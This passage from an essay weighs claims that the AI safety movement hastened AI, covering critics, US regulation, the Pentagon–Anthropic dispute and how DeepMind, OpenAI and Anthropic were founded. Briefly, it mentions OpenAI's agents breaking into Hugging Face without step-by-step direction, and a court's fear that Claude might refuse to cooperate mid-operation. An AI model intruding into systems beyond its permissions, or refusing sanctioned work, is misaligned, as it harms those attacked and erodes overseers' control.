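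The opponents haven't clearly won. According to Freedom Bunker, which cites Reuters, Democrats swept the midterm elections in November 2026 and planned a wave of AI bills. One, from Representative Lori Trahan, would have independent experts test leading AI models against safety standards. Before the election, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a power to block the release of unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in court. Sacks predicted that federal approval of models would lead to "a surveillance and censorship state". Andreessen had made a similar prediction in his June essay, citing social media as evidence that any system for restricting speech keeps expanding. If Congress does create a power to block models, critics will have a much better case that safety advocacy delays AI than they had in 2023. They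 will still need to show how much of the law was due to the movement and how much to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Interests on both sides

Andreessen ends his June essay by promising that he and his firm will back as many AI builders as they can. He also wants "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever" and wants start-ups to be free to build as they choose. The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* describes how his firm's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, argues for policies that help what the firm calls "little tech". Andreessen therefore gains if people believe him, and he would probably have written much the same essay even if the danger were real. His concessions deserve more weight. He says there is "no question" that AI will make things easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, though he thinks existing laws and better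 defences are enough.

The politicians have interests too. The New Republic writes that Trump has bet heavily on data centres, and that the billionaire Peter Thiel and his network of technology investors funded Vance's rise. But supporting data centres is also a political liability for Trump, since AP reports that candidates in both parties were backing away from them. That makes it more likely that he believes what he says about AI's benefits, though he is still not an authority on the risks.

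Safety groups also depend on people with something at stake. a16z says that advocacy groups receive money from large philanthropic networks and from established companies that benefit from less competition. Sacks says that METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If he is right, METR may evaluate Anthropic leniently, or may favour rules that create more work for evaluators. Anthropic was also expected to go public that autumn. A slowdown could save it billions of dollars in training costs but could also let competitors catch up, so it isn't obvious whether Anthropic would benefit. Andreessen has a financial interest too, through his investments, so anyone who discounts a safety researcher's warning because of their salary should also discount his reassurance.

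Supporters of regulation can reply that the rules would bind them too. For example, the evaluators Amodei proposes would work inside Anthropic. That is some evidence of sincerity, but a company can gain from a rule that costs it money. Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $100 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would lose 0.2% of it, while a start-up with $200 million would lose half. If the start-up closed and its customers brought the large company more than $100 million a year in extra profit, the large company would gain overall.

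An exemption for small developers would remove most of that gain, so a company's position on such an exemption is better evidence of its motives than its willingness to accept the rule for itself. Sacks's complaint that Anthropic's preferred evaluators would also police companies "who aren't even at the frontier" is worth checking against the text of any bill. Trahan's proposal covers leading AI models, so it would not affect most start-ups, but one trying to build its first leading model would still have to pay.

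## Criticism from opponents of effective altruism and doubters of near-term AGI

Marc Andreessen thinks the AI safety movement slowed AI down. Other outside critics agree with insiders like Richard Ngo that it sped AI up, but several of them doubt that AGI is near. They mostly complain that AI companies have become too powerful, that people neglect the damage AI already does, and that armies are starting to rely on software that makes mistakes, rather than that a machine might escape human control.

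### Gebru and Torres: one ideology behind hope and fear

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres is a philosopher and historian who writes about human extinction. They argue that enthusiasm for AGI and fear of it come from the same beliefs. They call these beliefs TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are about transforming humanity through technology. Rationalism here means the community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on how to think better, and longtermism is the view that present decisions should give heavy weight to effects on the far future.

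In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres examine how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and trace much of the motive to eugenics. They argue that believers expect AGI to bring either paradise or extinction, and so see it as the most important project in the world. In their account, believers therefore fund, join and promote the project even while warning about it, and ordinary harms seem small to them by comparison.

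In a 2024 Salon article, Torres calls people who warn of extinction some of the industry's biggest champions. Apart from early investments, the article's best evidence concerns the years before DeepMind existed. In 2001 Yudkowsky set up the SL4 mailing list, whose stated subjects included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". The Singularity is a runaway process in which AI improves itself. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, posted on the list. Yudkowsky also helped start the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that ran from 2006 to 2012. Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke there in 2010, and Hassabis then asked Peter Thiel, another of the summit's founders, for money to start DeepMind.

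Readers can check most of Torres's claims against mailing list records and conference programmes. But if the mailing list was partly meant to hasten the Singularity, some of Yudkowsky's early influence came from enthusiasm for AGI rather than warnings about it, which complicates the charge that warnings backfired.

Torres writes that without the summit DeepMind might not have got off the ground, "or at least not when it did". These are very different claims. If Hassabis would have found another investor within six months, the summit brought DeepMind forward by at most six months. Torres also finds it plausible that there would probably be no AGI race without these people, but doesn't examine who else might have started one.

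The article ends with a call for governments to stop listening to the movement. Torres compares its members to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain. That is a reason to doubt their judgement, but people who caused a problem may also know where it lies.

The most thorough reply is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which grants that the label exposes assumptions people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite policies, but both believe AI will greatly shape the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting humans to become something else.

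The TESCREAL label covers Andreessen as well as Yudkowsky, so it is poor support for the claim that the safety movement has been net-negative. Some of the harm that Gebru and Torres attribute to the whole group would have been caused by people who regard that movement as an enemy. The link to eugenics doesn't support the claim either, because an idea's origins don't show whether the people who hold it made AI arrive sooner.

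### Attention and money for present harms

Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp work at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates problems such as algorithmic discrimination and the working conditions of people who train AI. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they say that longtermists and effective altruists draw attention away from such problems by multiplying the chance of extinction by a nearly endless number of future people. On this reasoning, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any problem that affects only the present.

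People can worry about extinction without that arithmetic. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today is 80 million expected deaths, more than die from all causes in a typical year. Brennan argues that the real dispute is therefore about facts. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. Müller and Spielkamp have a stronger objection to the 1% itself, because such figures come from asking experts about something that has never happened. That makes the number uncertain, but it doesn't justify replacing it with zero.

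Critics who say AI safety diverted money and attention point out that Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to AI safety research, and that its fellowship programme placed Max Katz in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the movement had money and access, but to show that it took them from anyone, critics would have to know where they would otherwise have gone. Open Philanthropy also funded causes such as global health and farm animals, so without AI safety the money might well have gone to malaria nets rather than audits of algorithms. It is more plausible that the movement diverted politicians' attention, since a senator's office can study only so many problems.

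AlgorithmWatch and DAIR would both benefit if that attention moved to the problems they study. Torres was a longtermist before deciding that the ideology was harmful, and so has both inside knowledge and a possible grievance. Torres has also faced death threats and harassment, which makes it less likely that the criticism is just a way to sell books. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. This is close to what Yudkowsky wants, so the criticism can't be simple hostility to AI safety.

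Readers can check Brennan's account of the argument against Gebru and Torres's own explanation in *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Truthdig's transcript of a public event.

### Hao: belief in inevitability as permission

Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that OpenAI justified itself with the belief that AGI was inevitable. On that view, careful people should get experience with powerful systems before AGI arrives, which gives them a reason to build ever more powerful models, even risky ones. Her main evidence, which Ngo quotes in *What just happened?*, is that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, told her the company looked for things short of AGI that posed some of the same difficulties, in the hope of being ready for "the bigger leagues".

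Hao thinks the premise was false and that acting on it helped make it look true. She attributes the race to build giant models to OpenAI's billionaire backers, its ideology and Sam Altman's talent for raising money, and argues that the race "could only ever have arisen from the one place it actually did". In *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, an interview, she says researchers could instead have improved their algorithms so that models needed less data and computing power. OpenAI chose not to because that would have been slower, and it believed whoever built AGI first would take everything.

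Hao introduces the safety movement in *Gods and Demons*, the book's tenth chapter. She reports estimates that funding for safety research with ties to effective altruism passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that per year over the previous seven years. People on online forums encouraged newcomers to work at OpenAI and DeepMind as watchdogs. But Hao says the money came partly in response to the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The surge in funding therefore can't have started the race to build larger models, though it may have supplied people who kept the race going.

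As mentioned earlier, Ngo objects that Hao underrates how steadily computing gets cheaper. He points to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, and OpenAI was willing to spend eight times as much on a model as anyone else. After three halvings, or six years, others could afford the same model on their original budgets. If they doubled their budgets in the meantime, they would need only four years, and better algorithms would shorten the wait further.

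With these invented numbers, Hao is wrong that only OpenAI could ever have built such models, but OpenAI still brought them forward by several years. Ngo's objection therefore refutes the strongest version of her claim but leaves open how much OpenAI's choices mattered. Hao reports that Amodei pushed for larger models while others were sceptical, which is some evidence for her view. If potential competitors were sceptical too, they would have moved more slowly. henryaj repeats this point but takes it from Hao and admits that the counterfactual is unknown, so Hao is still the only source for it.

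Even if Hao is right about OpenAI, her argument applies to only part of the movement. She writes that people who feared AGI and people who wanted it both treated it as "an increasingly foregone conclusion". That describes those who joined companies to build AGI safely, but campaigners for a pause must think people can stop AI, or their campaign would be pointless. Müller and Spielkamp make the same mistake when they accuse the field of technological determinism, the belief that technology advances no matter what people decide. Yet one of their examples is an article by Yudkowsky with "Shut it All Down" in its title.

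Hao has a book to sell, and Ngo thinks it is often an attempt to "score points" against the tech industry. But Hao began covering AI in 2018 and was one of the few journalists to get inside OpenAI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. Amodei could object if she had misquoted him, so her report of what he said is good evidence. Her claim that nobody else would have done what OpenAI did is about the whole industry, so access to one company can't establish it.

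### Marcus: warnings as free publicity

Gary Marcus argues in a March 2026 article that the movement gave AI companies free advertising. He considers today's language models unreliable and far from AGI, but says prominent campaigners insisted AGI was imminent. In his account, people believed these campaigners because they seemed independent of the companies. The companies became very rich, and the White House came to see language models as critical to the nation's survival.

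He lists several resulting harms. Governments have begun to use unreliable AI in war, which he thinks could cause thousands or even millions of unnecessary deaths. Cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography get less attention than they deserve. When real AGI arrives, people may ignore warnings about it because they have heard too many false alarms.

The point about independence is a good one, because everyone expects a company to boast about its product and investors learn little when it does. But a critic who says the product might be powerful enough to end the world seems to have no reason to exaggerate its abilities. One reader of Marcus's article calls this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats the seller's exaggerations.

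But Marcus doesn't name an investor or official whom the warnings persuaded. His evidence is a post by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, some quotations from the writer Casey Mock, and the behaviour of Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon and who Marcus says was aggressive "perhaps in part" because of the hype. Investors also had better evidence than warnings, because they could try ChatGPT and see how many people used it. Yann LeCun thinks that predictions of extinction are terrible marketing. Fundraising documents or testimony from investors would help settle whether Marcus or LeCun is right.

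A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* doubts that the movement deserves much credit for public concern about superintelligent machines, since *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968, *The Terminator* in 1984 and *The Matrix* in 1999. This also weakens the publicity argument. If films had already spread the idea, the movement deserves less blame for spreading it, although a film can't persuade anyone that a particular company is about to succeed.

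Cory Doctorow, a writer and critic of the technology industry, goes further than Marcus and treats catastrophic risk as a marketing ploy. *Doctorow's reverse centaur belongs inside AI safety* agrees with him about fraud and exaggeration in the industry, but argues that these don't show that the risk is invented. Marcus avoids this mistake, saying that most of the people he criticises meant well and that society should work much harder on AI safety.

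Marcus has written about the limits of neural networks since 1998 and has staked his reputation on them. He would look wrong if AGI arrived soon, so he would probably dismiss forecasts of this as hype even if they were sound. That is a reason to check his technical claims, but it has less bearing on whether warnings attract money, since they could do so however capable AI becomes.

### Landau-Taylor and a question from 2013

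Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics at the research firm Bismarck Analysis, argued in *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* (January 2025) that the AI safety movement inspired software entrepreneurs by telling them that AI was the key to the future. He said the movement was about to make the same mistake with governments.

He also says the movement had fair warning. In 2013 he asked a couple of leading rationalists, including the head of MIRI, why they wanted to publicise the dangers of AGI when publicity might inspire people to build it. He recalls that both already knew of this worry and agreed they might make things worse, but neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risks or seemed very interested in the question.

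Landau-Taylor took part in these conversations, so he is a first-hand source for what people said. He was recalling them nearly twelve years later, and the story makes him look far-sighted. But anyone can work out who ran MIRI in 2013, and that person could contradict him. He also admits that he imagined the wrong kind of race, one against foreign projects instead of one between American companies chasing profit. Someone inventing a prediction would probably have made it more accurate. The conversations most likely took place, but he is less reliable on how much thought the leaders had given the question, because people often fail to defend a decision well when asked about it in passing.

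If he is right, the leaders knowingly took a risk, which affects how much blame they deserve but not the estimate of how much they sped up AI.

Although he accuses the movement of doing harm, he doesn't accept that earlier AI is worse. As he describes it, the usual case for delay is that governments will handle AGI better if they have longer to prepare. He thinks American institutions have been getting worse for decades, so a delay could just as easily put AGI in less competent hands. If he became convinced that AGI was coming soon, he would want it sooner. In his view, the movement failed by its own standards, but the acceleration wasn't necessarily bad.

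LessWrong commenters on *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* reply that most people who want more time want it for technical research. Alignment research accumulates even while governments decline, because researchers can build on earlier results. This is the best reply to the essay, which says almost nothing about such research. The reply depends on the research making progress, however, and one commenter who makes it doubts that even 100 years would be enough.

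Landau-Taylor isn't quite an outsider. Another commenter says he spent time in the wider rationalist community, and thinks he was also around Leverage Research, an organisation on the edges of that community. His advice to repair institutions instead of slowing AI also fits the interests of the circle he now writes for.

### The forecast that governments would militarise AI

Landau-Taylor predicted that if campaigners convinced the American government of AI's importance, the government would develop AI for military purposes, as it had with other powerful technologies, rather than halt it through regulation. He expected safety-minded researchers to end up in military laboratories, where they would continue to talk about safety.

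The main test so far is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The two were negotiating a $200 million contract, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work. But it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the later court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

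The next day President Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) quotes Hegseth as writing that American fighters would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". Marcus says the Pentagon then got a weaker contract from Altman.

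Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two different laws. In August a California court sided with the company, finding that the government had unconstitutionally punished it for speaking out (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. The court found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

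| Landau-Taylor's expectation | The position by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The government would want AI for military use | Correct: the Pentagon used Claude and demanded fewer limits on it |
| It would take charge of AI research | Not so far: it bought models from private companies |
| Safety-minded researchers would work for the military | Partly correct: Anthropic supplied the Pentagon but refused two uses |
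| Safety campaigners would be the ones who persuaded it | Unproven |

Marcus says that governments wanted AI so much that they took it "by force". In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon did something closer to the opposite and removed the company as a supplier. This was disruptive because the Pentagon relied heavily on Claude. MeriTalk reports that in June the Pentagon was only about two-thirds of the way through replacing systems built on Anthropic's technology.

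Both critics' arguments depend on the last row of the table, and the evidence for it is weak. The Pentagon was already using AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven in 2017, before the campaigns of 2023. Armies usually want powerful technology, so they would probably have wanted AI without any warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of military adoption was 95% if campaigners had persuaded officials of AI's importance and 80% if they hadn't. Adoption would then raise the odds that campaigners persuaded them by a factor of only about 1.2. Hegseth's contempt for Anthropic's limits doesn't settle whether they did, since officials could have believed the movement about AI's power and ignored it about the danger.

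Mock accuses the movement of never considering what people like Hegseth would do with a technology they had heard called "the hinge of history". This is too sweeping. One LessWrong commenter says fear of military uses kept the movement mostly away from governments until two or three years before Landau-Taylor's essay. Another commenter had already made Mock's argument under a post by Tegmark.

Government interest can also bring benefits. A different commenter on the essay estimates that about $100 million a year is spent on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable. Even if these figures are rough, a government could multiply safety spending many times over but could hardly do the same for spending on capabilities. Military development also isn't the only possible government response. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute announced an alignment research project supported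 by several governments and companies.

The dispute also led a safety-minded company to give up government work rather than drop its limits. The Pentagon could turn to a competitor, so the refusal may have prevented very little, and it may even have discouraged others. In an October court filing, 17 former national security officials warned that companies can't keep their safety promises if the Pentagon can exclude them over any safeguard it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

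### If AGI is not far off

In his 2025 draft, Marcus called it laughable to expect that the weaknesses of language models would all disappear within three years. He said these systems lacked stable models of the world, struggled with unfamiliar circumstances and couldn't judge how likely their beliefs were to be true. He saw no evidence that they could outcompete human scientists except in menial work such as completing code, and he found it hard to name a domain where they acted without human intervention.

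Several of these points looked weaker by late 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing each step, which was alarming but showed real autonomy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which an AI agent receives a sample of unknown material, a simulator of how heat passes through it, and the result of one heating experiment. The agent can design four more experiments before it has to estimate three properties of the sample, state how uncertain each estimate is, and predict a measurement it isn't allowed to make. Nobody tells it whether the simulator's physics is right. When the simulator left out real physics, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings.

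To do well, a model had to notice that its picture of the world was wrong and judge its own uncertainty, two abilities that Marcus lists as missing from language models. Clark has an interest in making AI look capable, though he reports that a competitor's model succeeded and that some of Anthropic's own needed their highest setting. The problem is also narrow and has a known answer, unlike most of science. Marcus was disputing forecasts of AGI within two or three years of mid-2025. Those forecasts could still fail, but he can no longer use his list as it stands to show that they are absurd.

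Landau-Taylor makes the more cautious claim that nobody has a sound argument for when AGI will arrive. Even if that were true, it wouldn't be a reason to think AGI is far off. One LessWrong commenter points out that it makes sense to build defences against asteroids without knowing whether one will hit the Earth next year.

If AGI is near, the complaint about neglected present harms would lose some of its force, because the catastrophe that draws attention away from them would no longer be imaginary. Torres's account of how the movement helped start AI companies doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and it would describe a more serious mistake if AGI is also dangerous. Hao's argument about OpenAI would still hold, since a company can hasten something by believing it inevitable, and its success wouldn't show that the belief was true when the company adopted it.

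If the movement's warnings about AGI were accurate, Marcus could no longer argue that it exaggerates or raises false alarms. He could still argue that it gives the technology publicity, because an accurate warning that a technology is powerful attracts investors at least as well as a false one. But an accurate warning also gives people a chance to prepare, so the movement would have done some good as well as harm. Landau-Taylor's forecast would be more likely to come true, because armies would want AGI more than they want chatbots, but by his own reasoning he would have to be glad that the movement had made AGI come sooner.

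## What the documents show about how the AI companies were founded and funded

Ben Landau-Taylor's *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* gives one of the most detailed lists of ways the movement helped to start the AI race. It names two early investors in DeepMind, a conference that preceded OpenAI, a $30 million grant, and the relatives, friends and investors behind Anthropic. Grant pages, company announcements and the funders' own statements confirm most of these connections but correct some details. They can't show directly whether the companies would have found the same money and people elsewhere. Readers have to estimate that for each company, and the answers differ a good deal.

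### DeepMind, 2009 to 2014

In an interview with Ferriss (2026), *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby says that a 2009 talk by Shane Legg "caused the foundation of DeepMind". He describes a video of the talk, in which Legg predicted that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 and warned that it might do things people couldn't control. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, Legg giggled and repeated the question. A year later he started the company with Hassabis and a third founder, even though he plainly knew the AI safety movement's central fear.

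Hassabis had his own motive. He told Mallaby that he reads scientific papers until four in the morning because reality is "screaming at me" to understand it, and that understanding it would bring him closer to what he would call God. Mallaby is fond of Hassabis and heard this more than a decade after DeepMind's founding, but someone with that ambition would probably have worked on AGI even if Yudkowsky had never written about it.

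Raising money was harder. According to a passage Ferriss reads from Mallaby's book, the closest Hassabis had come to finding a real investor was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who saw AGI as a search for "God's algorithm". Hassabis then went to a party at Peter Thiel's home. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), which draws on the *New York Times*, says he talked to Thiel about the bishop and the knight, two chess pieces with the same value but very different strengths. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor.

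Landau-Taylor and Torres both say that Hassabis met Thiel through Yudkowsky's circle. That supports Altman's remark about DeepMind's funding, at least in the sense that Yudkowsky had helped build the network in which they met. But making an introduction is a smaller contribution than investing, and it was Hassabis who persuaded Thiel to invest.

It isn't obvious that Thiel's money should count as the movement's money either. *Timeline of AI safety* lists him and Jaan Tallinn as key funders of the field's early organisations, but he appears to have last donated in 2015. According to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, he has since said that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be a Luddite, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". This could mean that he always liked AI more than he feared it, though he may have changed his mind.

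Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, did fear it. He read Yudkowsky's essays, wrote to him and met him in March 2009. Landau-Taylor calls him a "critical early investor" in DeepMind, which overstates his part. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn says he took no part in the first round, and that his fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company. He also sat on the board, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, so he may have had more influence than a 1% shareholder usually would, but DeepMind was already running when he invested.

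If Thiel had refused to invest, Hassabis might have lost a year or two, or given up, since few investors took AGI seriously in 2010. By 2012 his prospects would have been much better. That year a University of Toronto team used a neural network to win an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and large companies began competing for people who could build such systems. Google had already started its Google Brain group in 2011, and Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013. The movement's network therefore probably sped up DeepMind's founding by no more than a few years, and progress in neural networks by less, since many of DeepMind's researchers could have done similar work elsewhere. The movement's support may have mattered more for the goal of building AGI. DeepMind set out to do this when it was an odd thing for a company to say, and took that aim into Google when Google bought it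 in 2014.

### OpenAI, 2015

Early in 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter on AI safety. Landau-Taylor says that Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed the letter there, and notes that both helped found OpenAI within the year. The order of events is right, but the inference that the conference led to OpenAI is shaky, because Musk was already warning about AI in 2014. Fortune (2020) reports that Nick Bostrom's views had influenced him. Bostrom is hard to separate from the AI safety movement, so the movement did contribute to Musk's fear, but Musk would have had the same fear and money if he had never gone to Puerto Rico.

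Landau-Taylor also describes the institute as funded by Open Philanthropy. But Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area only in 2016, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, so its money is unlikely to have paid for the conference.

Fortune describes OpenAI as "a kind of counterweight to Google and DeepMind", and the founders gave the same reason in private. In a May 2015 email that Musk's litigation later made public, Altman told Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better for someone other than Google to get there first. The email shows that fear of AI in the wrong hands was part of the plan from the beginning, but it doesn't show that Altman felt that fear himself, because he was writing to a very rich man who was known to be afraid of AI and whose support he wanted.

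Musk came to believe that the founders had taken advantage of him in this way. The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that his 2024 lawsuit accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of manipulating him into giving $38 million. The case went to trial in spring 2026, and the jury found that he had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court decided the case on a deadline, so the outcome doesn't show whether the founders were sincere.

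There is some evidence that the founders treated their public principles partly as a way to recruit. Sutskever wrote to colleagues in January 2016 that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything in the meantime helped recruitment. He was writing about openness, but Tallinn has made a similar point about safety. Tallinn told the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu in April 2026 that heads of AI companies who acknowledge the danger seem more legitimate to their staff, who are clever enough to see it themselves. He cited the billions that Mark Zuckerberg has paid to attract researchers as "at least some evidence", saying Zuckerberg had to pay that much because he was dismissive about the risk. But Tallinn is pretty sure that many of the leaders mean what they say.

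The AI safety movement supplied the argument for founding OpenAI whether or not the founders were sincere, so their sincerity matters less than one might think to the question of who caused the race. If they really feared a Google monopoly on AGI, the movement had helped to frighten them. If they only said so to attract donors and researchers, it worked because the movement had persuaded some of those people that the danger was real. But OpenAI's strategy did not come from the movement, since the company at first promised to distribute AI as widely as possible, which Open Philanthropy thought might increase the risk.

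The movement's ideas probably mattered most, and its money least, in the founding of OpenAI. It's hard to see why Musk and Altman would have set up a non-profit in 2015, with no product to sell, if neither they nor anyone they wanted to hire had thought AGI was both near and dangerous. They might still have challenged Google for commercial reasons alone, and other companies would have done so eventually. Semafor reports that Tallinn offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI but in the end put no money in. Fortune had earlier called him an early backer of the company, but Semafor's account is more specific and is based partly on an interview with him.

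### The grant of 2017

Open Philanthropy's money arrived in March 2017, more than a year after OpenAI started. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), OpenAI had approached the funder about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing to give $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, oversee safety and governance work with one other director, and visit about once a week.

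Open Philanthropy documented its reasoning for the OpenAI grant unusually well. It expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, not from how OpenAI spent the money. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that worked only on risk. That looks like good forecasting, but the grant page contains no discussion of whether the money, or the endorsement that came with it, might make AI arrive sooner. The omission is surprising because this was Open Philanthropy's largest grant in the field, and it cared about AI because of the danger.

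Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It deserves credit for publishing this. Some of its advisers on AI therefore worked for the company it was funding, though that doesn't mean anyone acted in bad faith.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the grant to OpenAI as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. MIRI received $3.75 million the same year, an eighth of the grant to OpenAI. Hoffman argued that if OpenAI didn't really need the money, it must have been getting something else from the deal, most obviously approval. A major safety funder now materially supported the company. The approval may have affected where young researchers chose to work, though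 nobody has measured that.

The effect of the grant is easier to assess. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, someone who had reviewed the 2016 messages and talked to Karnofsky puts the probability that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". Given the dates, that is hardly in dispute. The same person thinks that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit company and looked for investors before 2019. The original donors might instead have given more. If the first guess is right, the grant delayed OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure, which is close to the opposite of what critics accuse it of.

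A sceptic in the same discussion replied that research of this kind depends on luck, and that money buys more chances. He compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. With *n* draws, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If OpenAI could afford 100 draws from other sources of money, it would have a 63% chance of success, and the grant would raise this to 73%. If it could afford 1,000, it would be all but certain to succeed without the grant, which would make almost no difference.

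The value of the grant depends on how much other money OpenAI could spend. A board member of Vicarious, another AI company of the period, answered that investors pay for a good story and modest milestones, and that OpenAI's original donors had in theory promised up to $1 billion. In practice Musk, the most prominent donor, gave $38 million over the first years. Compared with that, $30 million looks like a substantial contribution, and the sceptic's worry looks reasonable. But the grant was too small to explain OpenAI's success, and Microsoft's first investment in 2019 was many times larger.

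A commenter on *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* thinks the effective altruists who went to work at OpenAI sped up AI more than Open Philanthropy's grant did. The commenter guesses that these employees brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, but admits that this estimate is higher than most people's. The commenter also guesses that most of them would have gone there without the grant, considers the effect of its cash tiny, and calls it quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy has made.

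Karnofsky has not disowned the decision. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that, all else being equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare, but he called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been a negative force. He thinks OpenAI takes the risks more seriously than the company he would expect in its place. He also conceded that some of Open Philanthropy's decisions had unintended consequences, adding that "no philanthropist can be free of that". He was defending his own grant, and by then his wife was helping to run a company that former OpenAI staff had started, so his opinion of OpenAI is only modest evidence.

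The board seat gave the movement influence and some responsibility. Karnofsky was a director in early 2018, when OpenAI announced that Musk was leaving the board and that it was looking for more funders so it could invest more in computing power. A representative of the movement's largest funder was therefore on the board while OpenAI prepared to scale up, though the announcement doesn't show how Karnofsky voted. The seat later went to Helen Toner, another effective altruist, who took part in the attempt to remove Altman in 2023. That weekend, a forum commenter thought it quite possible that the decision would prove "a really major blunder", and also possible that it would prove one of the best ever made.

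### Anthropic, 2021 and 2022

The movement played a much larger part in Anthropic's case. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI around the end of 2020 with several colleagues, partly because they thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Semafor. Tallinn, who had first met Dario Amodei through MIRI, got in touch as soon as he heard, and then led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million.

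Tallinn knew at the time that he might be making things worse. "On the one hand, it's great to have this safety-focused thing," he told Semafor in 2023. "On the other hand, this is proliferation." He invested because he wanted a voice in AI companies and wanted to "displace money that doesn't care": if he bought the shares, an investor with no interest in safety couldn't.

Tallinn's strategy works as he describes it only if other investors were ready to fund Anthropic. In that case, his money changed who owned the company and hardly affected how fast it grew. He then did little harm, but the investors he displaced could put their money into another AI company, and the benefit of his strategy still depends on what he could do with his shares. If nobody else was ready to invest, he displaced no one and helped to create a new competitor.

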